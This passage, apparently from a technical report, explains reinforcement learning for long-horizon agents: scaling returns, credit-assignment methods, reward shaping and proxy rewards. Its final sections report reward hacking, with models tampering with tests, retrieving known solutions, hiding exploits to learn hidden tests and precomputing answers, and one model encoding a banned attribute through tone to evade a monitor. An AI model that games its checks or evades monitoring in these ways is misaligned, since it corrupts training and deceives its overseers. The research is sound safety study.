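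The strongest reason for caution is that RL may not need to teach the model very much. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 200 kilobytes of information, less than a typical phone photo, yet the model clearly improved at mathematics.

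To see what reinforcement learning (RL) had changed, researchers compared a language model's answers to 240 questions before and after RL, using 16 answers per question each time. Another language model sorted the answers by approach. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. RL had made the model favour some approaches it already used. Choosing among three or four known approaches takes at most two bits of information.

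About 13% of the answers after RL used an approach that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers are a small sample. If the original model used an approach once in 50 attempts, there would be a 72% chance that none of its 16 answers used it.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they gave models many attempts at each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, RL training on mathematics raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On many mathematics problems, this share fell even as the model became more likely to succeed on its first attempt. They prove that RL could produce both results only by making existing strategies more or less common.

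If RL mostly selects among existing abilities, pretraining largely determines what there is to select. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this with a controlled experiment on puzzles, in which models of ten sizes received amounts of pretraining that varied a thousandfold. At each size, more pretraining led to better results after supervised fine-tuning, and so to a better starting point for RL. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake a smaller one.

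So the millionfold gap is a poor guide to how much RL can improve a model at tasks it can already sometimes do. It is more worrying for long tasks unlike anything in the pretraining text, because the agent has more to learn and rarely succeeds, so each episode provides less than one bit on average. Running a thousand real shops for a year and recording only whether each made a profit or a loss would provide at most 1,000 bits.

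### What does more RL training buy?

If rewards provide so little information, improving a model through RL alone should take a lot of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to estimate this amount using charts OpenAI had published about its reasoning models. He compared RL training with *inference*, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, mostly to write out longer reasoning.

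In one chart of OpenAI's o1 model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training compute. A later chart that includes o3 fits this estimate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training compute.

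At first, developers could scale up RL without adding much to total training compute, because they used so little for RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. But by July 2025, Ord notes, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much for RL as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL compute makes total training compute 5.5 times as large. He concluded that the gains RL offers for relatively little compute would end after another 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

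Ord thought these poor returns fitted his information argument, but the two don't match as neatly as they seem to. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of compute C, as a + b log₁₀ C. If RL extracts only a ten-thousandth as much information from the same compute, performance becomes

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C$$

A constant inefficiency makes the curve start lower but rise just as steeply, so it can't explain why each further tenfold increase in RL helps less than a tenfold increase in something else. To explain that, the inefficiency has to get worse as training goes on.

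Longer answers could be the cause. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A 100-fold increase in compute would then allow only ten times as many episodes, which halves the slope. Reasoning does tend to lengthen during training unless developers limit it, but this effect is too small to explain Ord's most pessimistic estimate, that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much RL. With half the slope, it would take 10,000 times as much.

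The research organisation Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models use longer reasoning, which someone has to pay for each time. But it considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because it consisted of a few points read off charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers. RL also lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, so more inference cannot always replace RL.

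Epoch AI also argued that better methods change the slope, and that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a newer one needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

Khatri and colleagues had by then measured the returns to RL directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

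$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and C is the compute used so far. A (not an action here) is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. To go from half of the possible gain to nine tenths, total compute must grow ninefold if B = 1 and threefold if B = 2.

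Researchers used only the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour training run to predict the second half closely. Some changes to the method mainly affected the speed of learning, while others raised the ceiling on performance. In one comparison, calculating the model's final outputs more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. These results support Epoch AI's view that returns depend heavily on the method, and Ord's view that the gains from RL are tied to longer reasoning.

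Later measurements are mixed. Meta reported in April 2026 that the success rate of its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, although it measured this on the training problems. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to their runs, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Both kinds of forecast were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning problems.

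Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the most thorough test of agents trained from scratch. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game, both of which generate new levels at random. Average return did not allow reliable forecasts, because the size of a game's rewards doesn't track progress smoothly. The researchers therefore compared pairs of agents on the same levels, counted the higher return as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess.

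The ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 224 points means winning about 78% of the time. The forecasts were accurate for runs up to 100 times larger than the runs used to make them, and the largest run set a new record on Craftax.

Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law. Within the overall trend in Craftax, they found a range where the best network size shrank as compute grew. They connect this to a known problem in which progress on one skill holds back learning of another. They could also restart their games at will, and the language-model experiments used problems that a computer can mark immediately. Khatri and colleagues leave the study of agents that act over many steps to future work. A developer can't yet use any of these curves to work out how much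 experience an agent needs to run a business.

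## How can a late result be traced to the decisions that caused it?

Suppose an agent runs a shop that ends its first year with a profit. The agent signed a lease in January, rewrote the menu in May, changed suppliers in September, and made thousands of smaller decisions in between. The profit alone doesn't show which of these decisions helped. Researchers call working this out *credit assignment*. If training assigns credit to the wrong decisions, the agent will repeat its mistakes and drop good habits.

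### Waiting for the outcome or learning from predictions

Most methods estimate the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the outcome was than expected before the agent acted. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

*Monte Carlo* methods wait for the end of the episode. They take the return that followed an action and subtract the value of the state in which the agent acted. *Temporal difference* (TD) methods compare one prediction with the next:

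$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r_t is the reward for step t and V is the value function, usually a second neural network called the *critic*. Suppose the shop's only reward is 1 for a profitable year and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so that V is the predicted chance of a profit. The critic predicts 50% in January and 40% once the agent has signed the lease. After a hot summer, it predicts 80% in September.

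| Decision | Prediction before | Prediction or result after | Monte Carlo credit | TD credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the lease | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Rewriting the menu | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Changing suppliers | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The Monte Carlo credit for the lease includes the luck of a hot summer. Other summers will be cold, and the average over enough years will be correct, so the estimate is unbiased but has high variance. The TD credit for the lease leaves out the summer, so it varies less from year to year, but the effect of the weather is credited to the menu instead.

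However, TD credit is only as accurate as the critic. If the critic underrates a good lease, this bias will make training discourage good leases until the critic improves, no matter how many years training averages over.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes a common compromise. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the TD errors that follow an action, with shrinking weights:

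$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives TD credit, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo credit. With λ = 0.5, the lease gets −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.15. Even at λ = 0.95, a surprise 100 steps later keeps only 0.6% of its weight, so on long tasks the credit for an early decision depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions soon afterwards. Raising λ to 1 restores the weight of distant surprises, but also restores all the noise in between.

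### GRPO: the same credit for every step

A critic for a language model has to condense thousands of tokens into one reliable number, which is hard to train. A full-sized critic also nearly doubles the memory and computation that training needs, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Odysseus* (2026). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents. As in the training method described earlier, it compares an attempt's reward R_i with the average μ for a group of attempts at the same task. It then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

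$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an agent runs the shop for the same simulated month four times, scoring 1 if it meets a profit target and 0 otherwise. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every token the agent wrote in the two successful attempts gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every token in the other two gets −1.

In the first attempt, the agent ordered the same crates of cola twice, noticed, and cancelled one order. Training makes everything it did that month more likely, including the double order. In the second attempt, the agent found a cheaper supplier but later priced a two-dollar drink at 20 cents. Training makes the agent less likely to look for a cheaper supplier.

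GRPO is a Monte Carlo method, so such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts. Suppose double orders cut the chance of success from 50% to 45%. Their average credit is then about −0.1, which is correctly negative, but the credit in any one attempt is about +1 or −1. Roughly 400 attempts containing a double order are needed to bring the average two standard errors below zero.

Longer attempts contain more such decisions. Zhang cites a set-up in which programming agents averaged 64 turns (each a model response and the environment's reply) and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Training then has to adjust all of those decisions using a pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. Zhang also reports a study in which agents trained this way ended up repeating the same safe actions.

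### Using the outcome to look back

Hindsight credit assignment asks how much more often the agent takes an action in successful attempts than in general:

$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The denominator is the policy's ordinary probability of choosing action a in state s, and the numerator is that probability among attempts that later succeeded. If the agent emails a supplier 20% of the time in some state, but 40% of the time in successful attempts, the ratio is 2. By Bayes' rule, emailing the supplier doubles the chance of success.

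*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to estimate this ratio. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each past action. It divides this score by the average score in the same attempt and limits extreme values. It then multiplies the discounted final reward by the ratio, standardizes the result across the group and adds it to the GRPO credit. This step takes about 8% of training time, because the model only scores existing text.

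Dividing by the average is a rough substitute for dividing by the ordinary probability. Opening a door that blocks the only way forward looks equally probable with or without hindsight, so its true ratio is 1, but HCAPO can still give it extra credit. As a precaution, Tan and colleagues set negative hindsight credit to zero in successful attempts. The double order of cola would therefore keep its +1 from GRPO but get no bonus.

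*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the hindsight ratio without querying the model. The paper proves that, if an action always has the same result and success depends only on the current state, the ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. The ratio's logarithm is then the difference between the logarithms of two successive predictions, which makes the method very close to TD learning. GraphHCA estimates these chances without a critic, by merging identical states from all the attempts into one network.

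An earlier method, GiGPO, also relies on repeated states. When several attempts in a group pass through the same state, it compares the returns that followed and gives more credit to the actions that led to better ones. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this covers only states that recur within the group, and *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports that exact matches become scarce in complex environments. States often repeat in a simulated kitchen, but a shop almost never has the same combination of cash, stock and unread emails twice.

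*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes GRPO-style credit for the episode (A^E) with GiGPO's credit for the step (A^S):

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A_t^E + \lambda_t A_t^S, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

Here λ is a mixing weight, separate from the λ in generalized advantage estimation. The score c_t measures how unlikely the agent was to give its response, relative to its average response in that attempt. At an average step, c_t is 1, so λ is 0.75. If the double order has an episode credit of +1 but a step credit of −1 because other attempts did better from the same point, its combined credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. GACA can therefore discourage a mistake within a successful attempt.

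The reasoning behind c is that an unsure agent has probably reached a real choice. The researchers tested part of this by sampling new responses in 64 situations. Two responses led to different actions 18% of the time where c was higher and 10% where it was lower. However, different actions can still lead to the same result.

### Credit from the agent's own summaries

On long searches, an agent has to replace its older notes and results with a summary when it runs out of room. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, have the agent cite the turns that supplied the important evidence, and use those citations to assign credit. An agent could cite everything, so the method also checks each cited turn against similar turns in other attempts at the same question:

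- If at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed ones do, its positive credit gets a larger boost.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets no boost.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful ones do, its negative credit grows.

Other cited turns in successful attempts get a smaller boost, and uncited turns keep their GRPO credit. These weights never make a positive credit negative, so an uncited mistake in a successful attempt still gets +1. Self-Credit reduces the influence of such mistakes by making other turns count for more.

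### Scoring steps, restarting midway and setting sub-goals

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step. In mathematics, developers can train one on human judgements, or generate labels by having a model continue from each step several times. If enough continuations reach the right answer, the step counts as correct. An agent's steps, such as web searches, are harder to judge, and continuing from every step means running the agent's tools again each time. AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, uses TD learning instead and reports needing an eighth as much experience. SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer, but only during training. Scores for single steps are also open to reward hacking.

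Starting close to the goal avoids part of the problem, because few decisions then separate the agent from the result. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts training near the end of a successful example and moves the starting point back as the agent improves, much as Go-Explore did in its second stage. It also splits each attempt in two, so that the agent takes a few steps to a midpoint and then tries several continuations from there. If three of four continuations succeed and the average success rate across midpoints is one half, the steps leading to that midpoint are credited with the difference, +0.25. The method compares each continuation only with others from the same midpoint.

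Du and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached 96.1% success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. The method needs a successful example of every training task and a way to restart a task partway through, which a real shop lacks.

*Hierarchical RL* divides the task between a higher level, which chooses sub-goals or judges whole turns, and a lower level, which learns the details. In ArCHer, which Zhang describes as the pioneering version for language-model agents, a critic learns the value of each complete turn by TD learning. Those values serve as rewards for training the model's choice of tokens within the turn. Another method, PilotRL, passes credit from the plan to the steps and then to the tokens.

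A hierarchy can split a project of 10,000 steps into 100 sub-goals of 100 steps each, so neither level has to assign credit across more than 100 decisions. But a person or program must recognize when the agent has reached a sub-goal, and reaching it must help the project. For example, an agent given the sub-goal "open a second branch by June" can achieve it and still bankrupt the business. Zhang considers hierarchies the most promising approach for very long tasks, but finds that current ones typically have only two levels.

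### How much of the gain comes from better credit?

Reported gains over GRPO are large, but they are smaller in closer comparisons. The table shows the share of tasks solved. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a suitable product. BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that require searching a large collection of documents.

| Method and benchmark | Model parameters | GRPO | Closer comparison | Full method |
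|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO, ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% (GiGPO) | 91.4% |
| HCAPO, WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 72.8% (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| GACA, ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 93.1% (best fixed mixture) | 96.9% |
| Self-Credit, BrowseComp-Plus | 32 billion | 33.3% | 36.9% (summaries, equal credit) | 47.0% |
| Self-Credit, BrowseComp-Plus | 8 billion | 27.7% | 32.1% (summaries, equal credit) | 40.6% |

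HCAPO's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is smaller than the variation between HCAPO runs. Tan and colleagues also took the GRPO and GiGPO scores from earlier papers instead of retraining those models.

The GRPO score in GACA's row also comes from an earlier paper. With only episode credit in GACA's own set-up, the model scored 85.9%, so about 13 points of the 24-point gain came from something other than finer credit, perhaps longer training. GACA's other comparisons are more informative. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt cut success from 96.9% to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters where the step credit goes. Still, GACA beat the best fixed mixture by about five of 128 tasks, and the reported result comes from the version of the model that scored highest during evaluation.

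Self-Credit has the best evidence of the three. Training the larger model with summaries but equal credit led to attempts of about 41 turns, compared with 39 for Self-Credit and 13 for GRPO. Longer searches and summaries therefore account for less than 4 of the 14 points gained. The test had only 83 questions, though Yin and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds. Without the extra penalty for turns that recur in failures, Self-Credit's score fell to 34.9%, below that of summaries with equal credit, so assigning credit badly can be worse than giving every turn equal credit.

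GiGPO shows the same risk. It added 13 points in simulated households but did worse than plain GRPO on GAIA, a test of more open research questions that require web browsing and other tools. Using a small Gemma 4 model, Yin and colleagues measured 13.3% for GiGPO and 34.3% for GRPO.

Many other results in this field come from weak comparisons. Zhang audited 42 of the papers in full and found that only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of the methods they compared, and only 10 repeated the training to see how much results varied by chance. The gains on short tasks are probably real, since several groups find them with different methods, but their size is uncertain.

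### Would the gains carry over to long projects?

According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, and most methods assume a clear final reward. HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about six steps. Real projects can take thousands of steps, and people may still disagree about whether they succeeded.

Two of the experiments above used somewhat longer attempts. Self-Credit's attempts averaged nearly 40 turns, and Shi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Super Mario Land, where attempts often exceed 100 turns. In a test on one difficult stretch of the game, most versions of GRPO failed to improve the model, while PPO with a small critic that judged whole turns improved it substantially. However, the agent was rewarded on every turn for moving forward, so it seldom had to wait long for feedback. On ALFWorld, where the reward comes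 at the end, results with a critic are mixed. In figures reproduced by Tan and colleagues, PPO with a critic scored 54.4% and GRPO 72.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but with a 7-billion-parameter model PPO scored 80.4% and GRPO 77.6%.

The gains would carry over only if the estimated credit reflected what actually caused the result. Zhang proves that one can measure a decision's effect without bias by restoring the state before it, trying both the chosen action and an alternative, and comparing their average results under the same conditions. It may be impossible to tell from records alone even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the shop's records leave out the weather, and the agent happened to raise prices only on hot days. Sales on those days could be good even if the higher prices attracted nobody or drove customers away. One can replay the day at the old price in a simulation,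 but not in a real shop.

Without replays, the agent depends on a critic or a language model to judge its decisions, and that judge must stay accurate over long delays. It may assess the last ten steps correctly but misjudge a lease signed a year earlier. Developers could test for this in simulation by comparing the credit it assigns with replay results for decisions 10, 100 and 1,000 steps before the end. The agent must also succeed sometimes, as with plain GRPO.

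Finer credit also has to improve training enough to justify the extra computation. *AgentOPSD* (2026) points out that many methods bring back overhead that GRPO removed, such as a critic, a reward model or many extra attempts. A developer could instead use that computation to run more attempts with crude credit. Zhang expects precise credit to become the better use of computation as tasks get longer, but found no paper that tests this systematically. Such a test would train the same model with the same amount of computation on tasks of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and measure whether precise credit's lead over GRPO grows or disappears.

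## What should be rewarded when success takes months to show?

Credit assignment can only divide up a reward that already exists. An owner who wants a thriving shop in three years can't train an agent on that outcome, because the owner would have to wait the full three years for a single result. Anything the owner can measure sooner, such as this week's revenue, is a *proxy*, a measure that usually rises and falls with the real goal. Training reinforces any action that raises the proxy, even if it damages the goal.

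### A price rise that looks good for a month

Suppose the shop takes in 1,000 dollars a week. If the agent raises prices, revenue goes up to 1,300 dollars for four weeks. Then many customers switch to a rival, and revenue stays at 800 dollars a week for good. With a weekly discount factor γ, the returns from keeping and raising prices are

$$G_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1000}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{raise}} = \frac{1300(1-\gamma^4) + 800\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}$$

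The two are equal when γ⁴ = 0.6, so γ is about 0.88 and the planning horizon is a little over eight weeks. An agent raises prices if its horizon is shorter than this and keeps them unchanged if it is longer.

| Weekly discount factor | Planning horizon | Return from keeping prices | Return from raising prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.8 | 5 weeks | 5,000 | 5,476 |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 20,000 | 17,855 |
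| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 100,000 | 81,970 |

A high discount factor doesn't help if training episodes end before the bad weeks. If every episode stops after four weeks, raising prices earns more at any discount factor. Even with no discounting, an episode has to last more than ten weeks before the higher prices earn less in total. If customers took a year to leave, each episode would have to last longer than a year. To avoid the wait, the owner has to base the reward on an earlier sign of trouble, such as a fall in the number of regular customers.

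### Bonuses that don't change the goal

*Reward shaping* adds bonuses to guide an agent towards a distant reward, but it can go wrong in simple ways. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent on a simulated bicycle a bonus for riding towards a goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates the problem with a few numbers. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. Each round trip therefore earns 1 point, and with no discounting the bicycle can collect more than 100 points by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

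Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the change in potential when the agent moves from s to s′:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of n steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

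Designers set the potential of the final state to zero, and in a task that never ends the first term shrinks to zero. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the same policy remains best. In Klassen's example, potential rises by 3 at each position nearer the goal. A move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, so a round trip loses 2 points overall, just as it did without the bonus.

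Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environments. For example, a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball may end up collecting the ball instead of scoring (Brown University, 2024). DreamerV3 avoided this problem in Minecraft because it earned a point for each item only the first time it got that item in an episode.

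The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent would then learn at once how much each decision helps. But an owner who knew those values would already know how to run the shop. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates. So the owner can use a rough guess, and a bad one will only slow learning. The gain may be small, though. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that such bonuses barely sped up learning on a simulated humanoid robot, although their exact size mattered less than with ordinary bonuses.

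The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the designer's original objective. If that objective is four weeks of revenue, even perfect shaping will help the agent learn more quickly to raise prices.

### What can tests, rubrics and model judges score?

The automatic rewards used to train language-model agents are also proxies. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team says such a reward should be practical for large-scale training, capture what the user wants, and stay accurate when a model trains against it. The team argues that most methods meet only two of these requirements.

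The Qwen Team builds its tests from programmers' corrections to public software, and keeps a test only if it fails before the correction and passes afterwards. Tests are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute, but they cover only part of what users want. Some tasks had instructions of just a few words or referred to private chat messages. Some tests required a program to reproduce a typing error, so an agent could do the work well and receive no reward.

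An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. The Qwen Team closed the obvious loopholes in its training tasks, then reviewed attempts by one of its models. In 4.3% of the attempts, the model retrieved material containing the solution. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on the results would tend to reinforce this behavior. The model tampered with the test software more often, in 8.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed only 41% of the time.

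The team then added a model that checks the quality of each task and a monitor that watches how the agent works. On three sets of programming problems, the share that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

*Rubrics* break a judgement into separate questions. For a web page, these might cover whether the buttons work, how the page looks and how easy it is to use. A language model usually does the scoring. If the model only reads the page's code, an agent can raise its score by writing more code. The Qwen Team therefore uses a judge that opens the page in a browser and tries it out as a user would.

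Model judges can also assess work that has no fixed list of requirements. For long programming projects, the team has an agent explore the finished code and compare it with the specification over several rounds. Training on examples this judge selected worked better than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data. This shows that the judgements contain useful information, but using them directly as rewards would be a harder test, because it would also reward a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

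Model judges seem good at spotting crude cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model detected clear cases very well and that extra hidden tests added little. Research projects are harder to judge. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the judge must check both that the agent did what it reports and that the evidence supports its claims. The survey concludes that checking an agent's work is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability.

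A critic can also provide a reward sooner by predicting the final score partway through an attempt. However, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that such predictors can be sensitive to changes in the agent or its harness. Since training changes the agent, a predictor can become less accurate as training proceeds.

### How often do agents cheat on long tasks?

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, its reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs illegitimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes the figure to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents it as a finding about AI agents in general, not about a particular model.

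The test suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which METR estimates would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had already removed or changed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. It normally runs a model six times on each task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Unflagged cheating still counts as success, which is one reason to read 16% as a minimum. If a developer used the uncorrected scores as rewards, about one in six rewards on these long tasks would be for cheating.

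Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

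How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. On one task, speeding up a program, it cheated in all 21 runs by computing the answer in advance and storing it.

Asking a model not to cheat made little difference in METR's tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for several prompts. One model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions and 80% with "Please do not cheat". When METR told it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time.

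Rogero also collects evidence about newer models. On an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution.

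In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for a link with task length. They gave agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a 1,500-line data reader to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined features. In a database project, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while the hidden tests required both in one query.

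Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the drop in score from visible to hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. One agent submitted a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers.

However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and the gap also includes honest failures, since an agent may build two working features and fail to combine them without gaming anything. More capable models had smaller gaps, which is consistent with some of the gap being honest failure. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses longer chains of steps as a proxy for longer tasks, and found reward hacking rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. So cheating on long tasks is common enough to corrupt training, but nobody has shown that length causes it. Longer tasks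 are also harder, and Rogero cites evidence that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

### MONA: foresight from a judge

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by finding it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices the hack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) proposes a method for multi-step hacks, in which the early steps earn no reward themselves but make a later reward possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to expose the hidden tests look like an example, because knowing the tests would help only in a later submission.

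The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL chooses actions for their expected total reward, while MONA looks only at the present step:

$$\text{RL:}\ \max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\ \max_{a_t}\ \left[r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is a judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The judge must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a later reward unless the judge thinks doing so is a good idea.

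In the shop, raising prices earns an extra 300 dollars this week but costs about 2,445 dollars in later revenue, using a discount factor of 0.95. A judge who foresees just over an eighth of that loss gives the agent enough reason to keep prices as they are. The judge can be quite inaccurate, as long as the mistakes don't reverse the ranking of the two choices.

This is a form of reward shaping, but Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to it. Their bonuses cancel out over a whole episode, and a MONA agent never adds up rewards over a whole episode. The judge's opinion can change which policy is best, and MONA depends on this effect.

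Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the same rewards but wrote better programs.

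In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and scored about as well as possible without that information.

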